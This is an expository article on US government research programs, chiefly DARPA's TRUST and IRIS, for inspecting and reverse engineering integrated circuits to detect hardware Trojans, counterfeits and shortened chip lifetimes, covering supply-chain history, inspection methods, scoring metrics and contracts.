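# United States government research programs for chip inspection and reverse engineering

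## Why governments inspect chips, and how a chip is read

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon carrying transistors joined by stacked layers of metal wiring. Since 2007 the United States government has paid companies, universities and its own laboratories to take chips apart, image their layers and work out what the circuits do. The work is mainly defensive. Weapons, radios and satellites depend on chips from foreign factories, and the Defense Department wants to know whether anyone has altered or faked the chips. Two agencies sponsored most of the research: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk work for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies.

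### What is on a chip

A transistor is an electrical switch. Designers combine a few transistors into a logic gate, which performs one elementary operation such as AND or OR, and build everything else from gates and storage cells that hold one bit each. A modern chip has anywhere from a few hundred thousand to many billions of transistors, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 academic papers on reading chips. The transistors sit at the bottom of the chip, beneath layers of metal wire, and vertical metal plugs called vias connect one layer to the next.

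The industry labels each generation of chip manufacturing with a process node, a figure in nanometers (billionths of a meter). A smaller figure means finer features. The most advanced node was 90 nanometers in 2005, and the most advanced nodes since then have reached 3 and 2 nanometers.

Two kinds of file matter for inspection. The layout file, usually in GDS II format, contains the drawings of every layer of the chip, which the designer sends to the factory. The netlist lists the circuit's components and the connections between them, without any geometry.

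An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip made to do one job for one customer. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of logic with no fixed function. The buyer sets its function by loading a configuration file, called the bitstream.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. For example, a few extra gates might shut the chip down when it receives a particular input. Counterfeiters, by contrast, are after money, and they pass off worn, relabeled or copied parts as new and genuine. A counterfeit may fail in service even if it contains no malicious circuitry.

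### How the factories moved away

In 1961 and 1962, the Defense Department and the space agency NASA bought every integrated circuit the industry made. They still bought 72 percent in 1965, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Commercial demand then outgrew theirs. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, estimated that the military share was about 7 percent in the 1970s and between 1 and 2 percent by 2004. The board estimated defense-related demand at $3.6 billion, compared with world sales of $214 billion, but warned that the first figure was very rough because it included chips in ordinary office computers. Custom chips accounted for perhaps $300–400 million. Defense remained a small part of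 the market in 2023, when ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* put defense and aerospace at between $6.84 billion and $25 billion of a $526.8 billion market.

Chip production left the United States in stages. From the mid-1960s, American firms moved the labor-intensive work of assembly and packaging abroad in search of lower wages. Fabrication followed later, because design first had to be separated from manufacture. In the late 1970s, researchers at Caltech and Xerox built software for designing large chips with federal support. From 1981, a DARPA-backed service called MOSIS let researchers upload a design as a file and receive finished chips from a cooperating factory. The National Academies suggest that MOSIS may have partly inspired the business model of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, founded in 1987 to make only other firms' designs. DARPA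 therefore helped separate design from manufacture, and it later funded efforts to control the resulting risks.

Factories of this kind, called foundries, had to spread their costs over many customers because a full-scale plant cost close to $3 billion by 2005. Wages no longer explained where companies built plants. The Defense Science Board quoted an industry study that found manufacturing only 10 percent cheaper in China than in the United States, and 7 percent cheaper in Taiwan. The study attributed the difference to government policy, especially long tax holidays. The board expected 59 plants worldwide to use the newest size of silicon wafer by the end of 2005, 16 of them in the United States. Most of the 16 made only memory or processors, and at least one but no more than three could make trusted chips for the military. The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 percent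 in 1990 to 12 percent by the time the National Academies reported in 2024.

The Defense Science Board had looked at the subject once before, in a report on semiconductor dependency (1987) that judged the military's reliance on foreign sources to be modest.

### A customer with little leverage

The Defense Department accounts for only 1 or 2 percent of the chip market, too little to dictate where the industry builds, and its orders suit foundries poorly. Foundries earn their money on long runs of identical parts, but military programs want many different designs in tiny quantities. The set of masks (the stencils that print a chip's layers) for a single 90-nanometer design already cost more than $1 million in 2005. Pooling orders does not solve this. The National Academies found that even an increase from 10,000 units to 100,000 would fall short of what a modern development cycle needs. The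 trade journalist Sandra Erwin wrote in *Global industrial trends spell doom for defense* that the suppliers still in the United States regarded the military as an undesirable customer.

The department also buys finished systems, such as aircraft and radios, and the designers of their subsystems choose the chips. The Defense Science Board found that even the main contractors knew little about where those chips came from. Military systems also stay in service for a long time, and by the time a complex one enters production, its chips are often close to going out of production. The people who maintain it then have to find old parts wherever stock remains, which makes it easier for counterfeiters to sell to them. The Pentagon issued its policy on keeping counterfeits out of the supply chain in 2013 (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*).

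One answer was to secure a factory. In October 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy on trusted chips, and in 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry to have sensitive chips made in accredited factories with cleared staff. IBM was the first supplier. The contract's later history, which Blessing also traces, shows how weak the customer's position was. IBM sold its chip plants to Emirati-backed GlobalFoundries in 2015, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing anything finer than 12 nanometers, which the Pentagon had not expected.

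The trusted-supplier rules covered only ASICs, not off-the-shelf parts, as a participant pointed out at a 2016 National Academies workshop. Off-the-shelf parts include FPGAs, which came overwhelmingly from offshore plants and which DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) called the dominant chip in modern weapons. The exposure extends to older chips as well. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that reliance on older, Chinese-made chips reaches deep into the defense supply base.

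### The 2005 study and the first program

The inspection programs began with the Defense Science Board's report of February 2005, although the board had a low opinion of inspection. Among other dangers, the report warned that a foreign factory could steal the secrets in a design, add a Trojan, or slightly shift the process or the spacing of lines so that chips wore out early. The board wrote that electrical testing and reverse engineering "cannot be relied upon to detect undesired alterations." It argued that trust had to come from control over manufacture, and it wanted every custom chip in a mission-critical subsystem to come from a trusted foundry.

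That verdict had less support than its wording suggests. The report bases it on a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, and reprints a single slide. Goodall argued that electrically testing every possible behavior was probably computationally intractable, and that imaging through the package would need to resolve individual devices through heavy noise. He also asked how the cost would compare with that of building a small factory. These are good objections to testing a chip without damaging it, but the slide does not cover taking a chip apart layer by layer, the method the later programs mostly relied on.

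Elsewhere the same report recommended the research that its summary seemed to rule out. It called for standing groups to track the state of the art in reverse engineering and chip testing, techniques to detect subversion and attribute it to an opponent, and a yearly competition to measure how well the defenses worked. It also called for a hostile analysis of FPGAs, which nobody had begun. It recommended keeping the results secret because an adversary who knew what American inspectors could detect would design around them.

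The board had no example of a sabotaged chip. Its example of a successful operation was from the early 1980s, when Soviet agents intercepted typewriters on their way to the American embassy in Moscow and modified them to copy every document typed. The board reasonably inferred the threat to chips from the opportunity for sabotage, but researchers in the programs that followed had to make their own Trojans so that they had something to detect.

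DARPA had an adviser on the task force, and it acted within two years. It said its program, TRUST, set out to solve a problem identified in the 2005 study, and that the country had no comprehensive program to certify that the chips in its weapons were free of malicious circuits. Program managers at the time had no way to know whether a given manufacturer was reliable, according to Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008). DARPA asked for proposals in January and March 2007, and that October the University of Southern California received part of a $13 million contract to make test articles, according to Defense Industry Daily. Test articles are chips or designs produced for a program, often with hidden changes, to measure how well inspectors do. By February 2008, three vendors had contracts for the first phase.

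### Reading a chip, step by step

The survey by Karadağ and colleagues divides the process of recovering a netlist from a chip into five stages, and this outline has stayed stable for two decades.

The analyst first removes the plastic, metal or ceramic package to expose the silicon. Often one specimen is cut straight down through all the layers, and this cross-section reveals their thickness and materials. The next step is delayering, which removes the layers one at a time by chemical etching, polishing or an ion beam so that each can be imaged. Delayering destroys the chip and leaves little room for error, because the surface has to stay flat across the whole chip and the operator has to stop at the right depth. Going too far erases wires that no one has yet recorded. X-ray tomography can see through the layers instead of removing them, by combining views from many angles into a three-dimensional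 picture. DARPA included it in TRUST from the start.

Analysts then image the chip. Its features are smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so they use a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and records what comes back. One kind of detector distinguishes metal from insulator well, and another shows the fine relief of the transistors. Each image covers only a small patch, so analysts capture a full layer as a grid of overlapping images.

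In the third stage, software joins those tiles. It matches the overlaps, corrects small position errors across the whole mosaic, and then aligns each finished layer with the ones above and below, so that a via in one image lines up with the right wire in the next.

In the fourth stage, the software must identify every wire, via and transistor in the pictures. Manufacturers build logic from a limited set of repeated patterns called standard cells, so a program given the set can search for them. People once did this by crawling over printed photographs. Machine learning now does much of it, but a model trained on one chip often performs poorly on another because materials, shapes and image quality vary.

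Last, the program traces each wire from gate to gate and writes out the netlist.

Errors made early carry through to the end. A speck of dust can hide a via, which leaves a broken connection in the netlist. Software that is right 999,999 times in a million will still make about 100 mistakes on a chip with 100 million features. Karadağ and colleagues concluded that perfect results require several specimens of the same chip, and that full automation is unlikely soon. The need for skilled operators and costly instruments still limits the work most. Of the 40 open academic studies of chip reading that disclosed how fine a node they had tackled (leaving out very old ones), only four dealt with 22 nanometers or below. Government and commercial laboratories may well be ahead.

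An FPGA needs a further step, because delayering reveals the grid of uncommitted logic but little about what the owner has loaded into it. The bitstream determines the chip's function, and the vendor usually keeps its format secret. In 2008 DARPA knew of no way to check a bitstream without the vendor's tools.

### Checking a known design, and recovering an unknown one

What happens after imaging depends on whether the inspector has the design.

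When the inspector has the chip's layout file or netlist, the task is verification, which means checking whether the chip matches the design. Software overlays the recovered shapes on the layout, or compares the recovered list of connections with the netlist, and reports the differences. The inspector doesn't need to understand what the circuit does. Two numbers measure the quality of the check. The probability of detection is the chance that an inspection flags a real change, and the probability of false alarm is the chance that it flags something nobody changed. Raising the first tends to raise the second, so an inspector who reports every smudge will miss no changes but will also reject many good chips.

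Without a design, the task is full reverse engineering, which is much harder than verification. When an image is blurred, an analyst verifying a chip can check the design to see what should be there and re-examine that spot. If an analyst without the design misreads the blur, the resulting wrong connection looks like any other. The standard cells may also be unknown, so the analyst would have to work them out from the images before using them to read the circuit.

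Even a flawless netlist doesn't explain what a chip does, because design software discarded the designer's names, comments and division into modules when it turned the description into gates. Specialists call the result a "sea of gates." Software can group gates that seem to belong together and compare the groups with known circuits, but a person still has to make sense of the output. It is also hard to know when to stop. An inspector who can compare the chip with a drawing is finished once every difference is explained, but proving that an unfamiliar chip contains nothing hidden requires accounting for all of it.

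Verification cannot detect a Trojan that was already in the design when it went to the factory, because the chip will match the drawing. The Defense Science Board thought this was the more likely route, because the design and mask data gave an intruder the best opportunities to change a circuit's function. Designers also buy blocks of circuitry from outside firms, often without seeing how they work, and checking one of those blocks means recovering its function. Delayering destroys the chip, so whether it is used for verification or to recover function, the result applies to other chips only if they were made the same. That is a reasonable assumption for a change to the masks, which affects every unit, but a poor one when a few altered parts have been slipped into a shipment.

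Checking a chip against its design and reverse engineering an unfamiliar chip require the same microscopes, the same sample preparation and largely the same people up to the point where the netlist is recovered. DARPA described checking an untrusted foundry's work as "basically a combined destructive and non-destructive reverse engineering task." A laboratory that can confirm that an American chip matches its design can therefore do most of the work of reading a chip whose owner never meant to share the design. Karadağ and colleagues note that the same methods can be used to extract design secrets.

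### The programs

- 2007: TRUST (Trusted Integrated Circuits), DARPA. Finding changes in a chip when the inspector has the design.
- Early 2010s: IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits), DARPA. Working out what a chip does when the inspector lacks the design.
- Early 2010s: TIC (Trusted Integrated Chips), IARPA. Dividing manufacture between factories so that no untrusted one holds the whole circuit, an approach that IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips* page calls split manufacturing.
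- Mid-2010s: RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), IARPA. Imaging an advanced chip quickly.
- Mid-2010s onward: the defense laboratories, linked through the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), which check hardware and software for military programs. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2018 lists money to improve the department's ability to "evaluate and validate trust" in parts.

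## DARPA's TRUST program: finding changes in a chip whose design is known

TRUST ran from late 2007 until about 2011 and dealt with cases where the inspector has a good copy of the design. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008) described the general case in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*. At some point in a chip's production, the government has a version of the design that it trusts. The design then goes to a party that the government doesn't trust, such as a foreign factory or a supplier of design software. A trusted party measures what comes back and compares it with the earlier version. The comparison is difficult because the two versions often take different forms, such as a drawing and a piece of silicon.

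### Three tasks

Dean Collins, the deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, presented it at a symposium in San Jose in March 2007. Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, listed five hard problems: how to trust a chip's design, manufacture, testing and packaging, and how to tell whether anyone had tampered with it after installation. The program itself was narrower, and by 2008 DARPA was concentrating on the design of ASICs, their manufacture in an untrusted factory, and FPGAs.

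DARPA considered the design task perhaps the most challenging. Commercial design software checks that a circuit does everything in its specification, but it generally doesn't check that the circuit does nothing else, so it can miss functions an intruder has added. The software itself was also a concern because it contained many millions of lines of proprietary code, some of it possibly written abroad. Its versions changed constantly, and some tools might need to contact the vendor's computers for part of their functions. One defense was to run the same design through tools from different vendors and look for significant differences in the results. This is less useful for circuit blocks bought from outside firms, because many of them contain unused functions for innocent reasons.

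The factory task was to compare a finished chip with its layout file. DARPA wanted performers (the companies, universities and laboratories it funded for the research) to handle chips at 90 nanometers and below, with nine or more layers, and to delayer only one device. This limit saves chips but rules out the extra specimens that Karadağ and colleagues consider necessary for perfect results.

Collins expressed mixed views of reverse engineering. On one slide, he repeated the Defense Science Board's conclusion that nobody could rely on it to find alterations. On a later slide, he listed destructive reverse engineering at a reasonable cost and speed as the first technical challenge. He also thought the government could learn from companies that already did reverse engineering, such as Chipworks and Semiconductor Insights.

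FPGAs had the same design problems as ASICs and some of their own. DARPA wanted methods, independent of the chip's vendor, to confirm that a bitstream contains the specified functions and nothing more and that it has loaded correctly, to protect it from later changes, and to tell one FPGA from another. Identifying individual chips mattered because anyone can buy the same model, program it differently and substitute it. Some FPGAs also had "private" functions that their vendors didn't disclose to ordinary users.

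The performers tried a wide range of techniques. One instrument cut into the chip with a focused ion beam while an electron microscope recorded the exposed surface. Some groups used Boolean equivalence checking, a mathematical method for establishing whether two logic circuits give the same output for every possible input. Others worked on physically unclonable functions, which are circuits whose responses depend on random manufacturing variations and can therefore identify a particular chip. Electromagnetic probes and pattern recognition were also studied.

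X-ray imaging was attractive because it leaves the chip intact, so it could in principle inspect the same chip that goes into the weapon. Delayering destroys the chip it inspects, so it has to rely on other chips being identical, and Collins listed how to determine this, even for chips on a single wafer, as an open problem. DARPA's 2008 overview does not give the X-ray team's resolution, which determines whether the method works at 90 nanometers.

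### Teams and money

Three government teams set and scored the tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, the group that plays the attacker. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California made the test articles, to give all the performers a uniform set. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where Wilt and his colleagues worked, devised the metrics.

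Raytheon, a defense contractor, was the system integrator and also worked on all three tasks, alongside BAE Systems, Analytic Solutions, R3 Logic and Cadence, a supplier of chip design software. Luna worked on FPGAs. The X-ray team consisted of ISI, the microscope maker Xradia, Stanford University and Argonne National Laboratory.

ISI therefore made the chips with hidden changes and also belonged to a team developing ways to find such changes. DARPA did not explain how it kept the two jobs apart. ISI lists two DARPA projects that match these jobs, although its descriptions don't name TRUST. In TAG, a "black hat team" built benchmark Trojans and analyzed the defenders' abilities. Expose, which ISI calls the first project of its kind, was on three-dimensional chip inspection with X-ray tomography.

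Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists $46.3 million in TRUST contracts, with no entry for Luna or the X-ray team. Raytheon received $33.3 million over three phases, with $11.9 million in October 2007, $10.7 million in December 2008 and $10.7 million in February 2010. The third phase was expected to finish a year later. The University of Southern California's contract for test articles, which ran until February 2012, was worth $13 million, more than a quarter of the total. DARPA received 29 proposals for the research that Raytheon won and only one for the test articles. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, later wrote that ISI's test articles for IRIS grew out of TRUST's results and infrastructure.

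### Why any change counted

DARPA's *TRUST* page defines the signal to detect as any change to the chip. This is simpler than what the page calls the traditional definition, in which the signal is a hardware Trojan.

Wilt and colleagues explained the reasoning for this. Security engineers usually draw a tree of possible attacks, estimate how likely each one is, and spend money where it reduces the risk most. Much of that effort goes into judging whether an adversary can get in. TRUST assumed that one could. Collins assumed an adversary with a nation-state's resources, including its own modern semiconductor industry, and plenty of manpower and patience. Such an adversary can reach the design, so security depends on whether an inspector can find the changes afterward.

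An inspector who counts changes also doesn't need to know what a Trojan looks like. Almost any circuit could be one, and in 2007 the program had no collection of real examples to learn from. But a team making test articles can plant a known number of changes in a chip, and a metrics team can count how many a performer finds.

The definition can't apply literally, because factories change designs for good reasons. They add patches of unused metal and cut holes in wide areas of wiring so that the chip polishes evenly, which engineers call "fill and cheese." Wilt and colleagues wanted the comparison to ignore these expected differences and find unexpected ones. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which differences to expect, and an adversary who learns the rules could try to disguise an addition as ordinary fill.

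The same assumptions about the adversary made inspection more expensive. An adversary may leave a design alone because the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit, so a factory's clean record is no evidence that its next order will be clean. Wilt and colleagues concluded that inspectors must check each design separately and use only data measured by trusted people.

The program focused mainly on detection, but they also considered prevention. For example, a circuit might monitor its own behavior and repair itself so that a Trojan never acts. They proposed to measure the probability that such a scheme stops the malicious function and the probability that it spoils a good design. Merely obscuring the design would not qualify, since a method that stops criminals may not stop a state.

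### How to score an inspection

Collins explained the scoring with the example of an adder, a circuit that adds two numbers. The adder has 2,048 transistors, two of them rogue, and sits on a chip with a million transistors.

If an inspector examines the transistors individually, finds one of the two rogue transistors, and wrongly flags four good ones, the probability of detection is 50 percent and the probability of false alarm is 4 in a million.

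If the inspector instead feeds numbers into the adder, gets a wrong sum, and declares the whole adder bad, the probability of detection is 2/2, or 100 percent, because both rogue transistors are in the adder. But the inspector has also marked 2,046 good transistors as bad, so the probability of false alarm is 2,046 in a million, about 500 times as high as before.

Tatum (2015) described the example in more detail in *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The adder handles 64-bit numbers. One alteration is always on and the other waits for a particular input, and together they corrupt the 61st bit of one possible output. A 64-bit output can take more than 18 quintillion values, so a tester who tries random numbers will almost certainly never see the fault. Collins's second inspector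 was very lucky, so the 100 percent is a best case for that kind of test.

Another of Collins's slides showed how such a trigger works. An added comparator checks the data passing through the chip against a stored value, 234 in his example. When the data equal 234, an extra gate inverts a control signal, but at 233 or 235 the chip behaves normally.

Tatum gave another reason for wanting to find the exact transistor. An analyst who knows where a Trojan is and how it works can judge at which stage the adversary inserted it and prepare for the next attempt. Knowing only that an adder gives wrong answers is much less useful.

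For these reasons TRUST set its targets per transistor or per wire. This was straightforward when inspectors compared a delayered chip with its layout, but results from the other comparisons had to be converted to transistor counts. Wilt and colleagues proposed to score FPGA tools on the smallest logic elements the tools flagged, counting each element as a certain number of transistors. For a design written as code, they would trace each suspicious part of the netlist to the finished layout and count the transistors there. They admitted that this was somewhat ambiguous, because layout software adds supporting circuitry that is not in the code. When a performer checked a purchased block of circuitry against its specification, it only had to describe the changed function in writing. The metrics team knew what it was looking for and could work out the number of transistors from that description.

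### The targets

TRUST had three one-year phases. Each successive phase required checking more transistors in less time and with fewer mistakes. The first four rows below come from Tatum, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Probability of false alarm, per transistor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
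| Transistors on the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Hours allowed | 480 | 240 | 120 |
| Transistors per hour | about 208 | about 4,170 | about 417,000 |
| False alarms expected at the limit | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The figures are goals, although Tatum presented them as the results of the adder test, which he called the first TRUST experiment. Wilt and colleagues gave the phase 1 figures as go/no-go milestones, the thresholds that decide whether work continues, and DARPA used the same term in 2008. The figures also could not have come from the adder test. A test with two altered transistors can only produce a detection rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, and the adder had 2,048 transistors, far fewer than the 50 million of phase 3. Collins showed the adder as an illustration on March 7, 2007, the day DARPA asked for research proposals and more than seven months before Raytheon had a contract.

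Wilt and colleagues also show that the 80 percent target in phase 1 applied only to ASIC design. The phase 1 target for untrusted factories and for FPGAs was already 90 percent, which fits DARPA's view that design was the hardest task. Later targets may also have differed between tasks.

None of these documents reports a score that a performer achieved. Wilt and colleagues and DARPA were writing in March 2008, during the first phase, and had nothing to report yet. The contract record shows that DARPA paid Raytheon for a second phase and then a third, so it was presumably satisfied with the company's progress. But agencies can relax a milestone or judge a team on other grounds, so the renewals don't show whether Raytheon found 99 percent of the changes or 70 percent.

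The program required the number of transistors per hour to rise 2,000-fold between the first phase and the third. The hours included both human and machine time, so adding analysts would not have been enough, and most of the gain had to come from automation.

The permitted false alarm rate fell 1,000-fold, but the chips grew 500-fold, so the expected number of false alarms per chip only halved, from 100 to 50. At those rates, practically every clean chip would produce some flags, and someone would have to recheck every flag before the inspection could pass or fail the chip.

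Suppose a phase 3 chip contains two altered transistors, as in the adder example. An inspector who exactly meets the targets will flag about two altered transistors and 50 good ones, so only about 4 percent of the flagged transistors will be altered. That is still a good result, since it reduces 50 million candidates to about 52, and an analyst can check each against the design. The analyst could start with flags that sit close together or on connected wires. On a phase 1 chip with the same two alterations, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged transistors would be altered.

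The targets are less impressive when applied to today's largest chips. At the phase 3 rate, inspecting 10 billion transistors would take 24,000 hours, or 1,000 days of continuous work. At one false alarm per million transistors, the inspection would also produce about 10,000 false alarms. A laboratory could shorten the inspection by using more microscopes, but it would still have to check the alarms.

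### What it takes to prove a target

A performer could find every planted change by luck, especially if there were only a few. So Wilt and colleagues calculated how large a test article had to be, and how many changes it needed, for a score to be meaningful at 90 percent confidence.

For detection, the formula simplifies when the performer finds all M altered transistors in a chip. The true probability of detection is then at least 0.1 raised to the power 1/(M + 1), with 90 percent confidence. Finding both rogue transistors in Collins's adder therefore establishes a probability of at least 46 percent. To establish 90 percent, the performer has to find every altered transistor in a test article with at least 21 of them. For the 99 percent of phase 3, the minimum is 229, again with none missed. If the test article has 1,000 altered transistors, the performer can miss some, but still has to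 find at least 913 to establish 90 percent.

Showing that a performer's false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes a large chip. Even a performer who raises no false alarms must examine at least 2,302 transistors. On the full phase 1 chip of 100,000 transistors, a performer could raise up to 87 false alarms and still pass. This is fewer than the 100 expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a performer with a higher rate could raise fewer than 100 by luck.

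The calculation puts techniques that can't locate a problem precisely at a disadvantage. Wilt and colleagues found that a single phase 1 chip is enough to establish a method's false alarm rate only if the method can narrow a problem down to fewer than 43 transistors. Coarser methods need several chips. A method that compares the electrical signature of a whole chip with that of a good one needs very many, because each chip yields only one data point. This helps to explain why so much of the money went to test articles.

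These formulas treat each altered transistor as an independent trial, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Transistors in the same Trojan sit side by side, and an inspector who misses one because of a blurred image will probably miss its neighbors. A block of 229 altered transistors therefore provides weaker evidence than 229 scattered over the chip, although scattered single changes may not closely resemble what an adversary would build.

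The same difficulty arises in going from transistors to chips. If an inspector has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each of two alterations, the chance of finding at least one is 96 percent. But if whatever hides one alteration, such as a speck of dust, also hides the other, the chance stays near 80 percent. Collins listed the independence of such measurements among the key technical challenges, and Wilt and colleagues warned that combining techniques that fail on the same things could make detection look better than it is. They suggested a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents how the measurements depend on one another.

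### What netlist matching leaves out

By 2015 a design center at the Air Force Research Laboratory had the TRUST tools. Tatum, then a second lieutenant, set out to find their weak points, but he ended up running his experiments at the Air Force Institute of Technology with a commercial program from Cadence instead. The program extracts one netlist from a circuit's schematic and another from its layout, then reports whether they match. His circuits were an inverter, a NAND gate and an XOR gate, built from university libraries with 600-nanometer transistors, more than six times the 90 nanometers DARPA was aiming at.

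The program matched all three gates when the schematic and layout had the same structure, but it also raised some false alarms. It failed to match two XOR gates that had the same function but different internal wiring, and two equivalent NAND gates after Tatum renamed one gate's output from Y to Z.

Tatum also found changes that the program missed. Neighboring conductors on a chip store a little unintended electrical charge between them. This parasitic capacitance slows signals, and too much of it can make a circuit fail. When Tatum included it in the netlists for the inverter and the XOR gate, the program still reported that the layouts matched their schematics. The log showed that the program had deleted the capacitance before making the comparison, as its rules specified.

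Tatum next drew four versions of a metal wire connecting two inverters: normal, wide, long, and both long and wide. All four produced the same netlist, because a netlist contains no geometry.

Tatum concluded that TRUST worked only at the level of gates and ought to test individual transistors as well. His experiments don't support that remedy, because they already compared transistors and still missed the changes. Detecting the changes required information about shapes or electrical values, which a more detailed list of connections would not supply. Wilt and colleagues had also described TRUST as scoring its performers on single transistors and wires from the start. Tatum also planned to try larger circuits, including a 16-bit processor, but the first one failed to compile with the libraries he had.

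His results are relevant to TRUST wherever a performer compared netlists alone. In the factory task, DARPA wanted performers to compare the delayered chip with the layout file, which contains the outline of every wire. That comparison should reveal a wire of the wrong width if the images are sharp enough. Even so, it would miss some of the slight process shifts that the Defense Science Board feared. A thinner layer of insulation, for example, would change neither the netlist nor the outlines of the wires.

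## DARPA's IRIS program: examining a chip without its design

DARPA began IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) in 2010, during the last phase of TRUST, to address two problems with that program. TRUST depended on a trusted copy of the design, which buyers of off-the-shelf chips rarely have. Its comparisons could also miss changes that only make a chip wear out early, such as thinner insulation.

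According to DARPA's *IRIS* page, the program aimed to derive a chip's function without destroying the chip, given only limited specifications, and to determine a chip's reliability by testing a small number of samples. The work covered digital chips, analog chips, and mixed-signal chips, which combine both kinds of circuit.

### Deriving a chip's function

A standard chip usually comes with a data sheet that describes its pins, supply voltage and intended behavior. An IRIS inspector would have to start from a document like this, recover the circuit, work out what it does, and then look for functions that don't belong.

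Inspectors had no design to compare the chip against, so they had to judge the circuit's behavior. The goal in DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011), a notice justifying a contract without competition, was still to determine "unambiguously" whether anyone had made malicious modifications. That goal was probably too ambitious, because a chip may contain test circuits or unused features that the vendor left off the data sheet, and their function alone doesn't show whether the vendor or an intruder added them.

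Analog circuits made the task harder. A digital circuit works with two values and consists mostly of standard cells that software can recognize. An analog circuit handles continuously varying signals, such as the voltage from an antenna, and its behavior depends on the sizes and electrical values of its components as well as their connections. The kind of netlist Tatum tested leaves out some of those values, so an inspector has to measure the components as well as trace the wires.

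DARPA also wanted to leave the chip intact, so that it could still go into a weapon or serve as evidence. That ruled out delayering, which provides sharp images of each layer. IRIS was to make up for this with advanced imaging, software that recognizes devices in the images, and computation to determine how the devices connect. DARPA called the last problem NP-complete, which means that an answer is easy to check but, as far as anyone knew at the time, can take impractically long to find as the problem grows. Following a wire through a complete set of images is easier than that, so DARPA may have been thinking of images with gaps, where many sets of connections would fit, or of searching for known circuits inside a larger one.

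X-rays offered one way to see the wiring of an intact chip, and DARPA was funding better X-ray sources in a separate program, Advanced X-Ray Integrated Sources. DARPA's April 2013 budget request listed the reverse engineering of chips as one use for them. An ordinary X-ray image records how much radiation each material absorbs, while phase-contrast imaging, which DARPA described as 1,000 times as sensitive, records how the material shifts the X-ray waves. The program received $4.5 million in fiscal 2012, but the imaging result DARPA reported for that year was on soft tissue rather than chips.

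### Estimating a chip's lifetime

A short life can be sabotage as well as bad luck. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) listed a deliberately reduced lifespan, along with added functions, among the changes that could make a military system fail. DARPA based this half of the program on four known ways in which chips age:

- **Negative bias temperature instability:** In one of the two types of transistor on a standard chip, a negative voltage on the gate (the control terminal) gradually traps charge, especially at high temperature, and the transistor switches more slowly.
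- **Hot carrier injection:** Electrons that gain enough energy inside a transistor lodge in its insulation or damage it, which weakens the transistor.
- **Time-dependent dielectric breakdown:** The thin insulation under the gate accumulates defects until they form a conducting path through it.
- **Electromigration:** The current in a wire pushes metal atoms along until a gap breaks the wire or a buildup touches a neighboring one.

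Manufacturers usually estimate lifetimes by running many chips at raised temperature and voltage until some fail, then calculating how long the chips would last in normal use. They need many chips because failures are rare. To be 90 percent confident that at least 99 percent of a large batch would survive a test, a tester has to put 230 chips through it with no failures. A maintenance depot with a few dozen spare parts for an old radar has too few to do this.

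IRIS aimed to use far fewer samples by relying on the physics of aging. A tester can measure how much a chip's transistors slow down under stress, so even a chip that doesn't fail provides data. A model of the aging mechanism can use that data to estimate when the chip would fail. The approach should work best for bias instability and hot carriers, which weaken transistors gradually, and less well for insulation breakdown, which gives less warning. A small sample also has to represent the rest of the batch, and it won't if a dealer has mixed worn, relabeled chips with new ones.

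### Test articles and contracts

The researchers needed chips with known functions and known defects, and DARPA again hired ISI to make them. DARPA skipped a competition because ISI was already doing this job for TRUST and had the team, the laboratories and the agreements with commercial chip companies. ISI also ran the MOSIS manufacturing service, so it could produce test chips cheaply.

The first installment of the contract, in February 2011, was $6.6 million. Defense Industry Daily lists another $8.4 million under the same contract number in August 2012. Together they roughly match the two-phase total of $14.9 million in DARPA's award notice. According to USC Viterbi, the project's leaders, Jeff Draper and Matt French, were to deliver about ten designs in three years. If those ten covered both phases, the average cost was roughly $1.5 million per design.

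Some test articles were finished ASICs, and others were design files for ASICs or FPGAs. A team that received a design file could work on recovering a circuit's function without first imaging a chip. ISI says its work on the project also included techniques for detecting counterfeit FPGAs and discovering the function of hidden circuit blocks. As in TRUST, then, it both supplied the tests and developed methods of the kind the program was testing.

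DARPA then awarded four research contracts in the summer of 2011. The largest, recorded in DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS)* (2011), was $12.0 million for Luna Innovations. Raytheon received $10.0 million, Case Western Reserve University $2.3 million, and Orora Design Technologies of Redmond, Washington, $1.8 million. Luna and Raytheon had both worked on TRUST. The award notices do not describe the work. ISI's contract for test articles was larger than any of the four.

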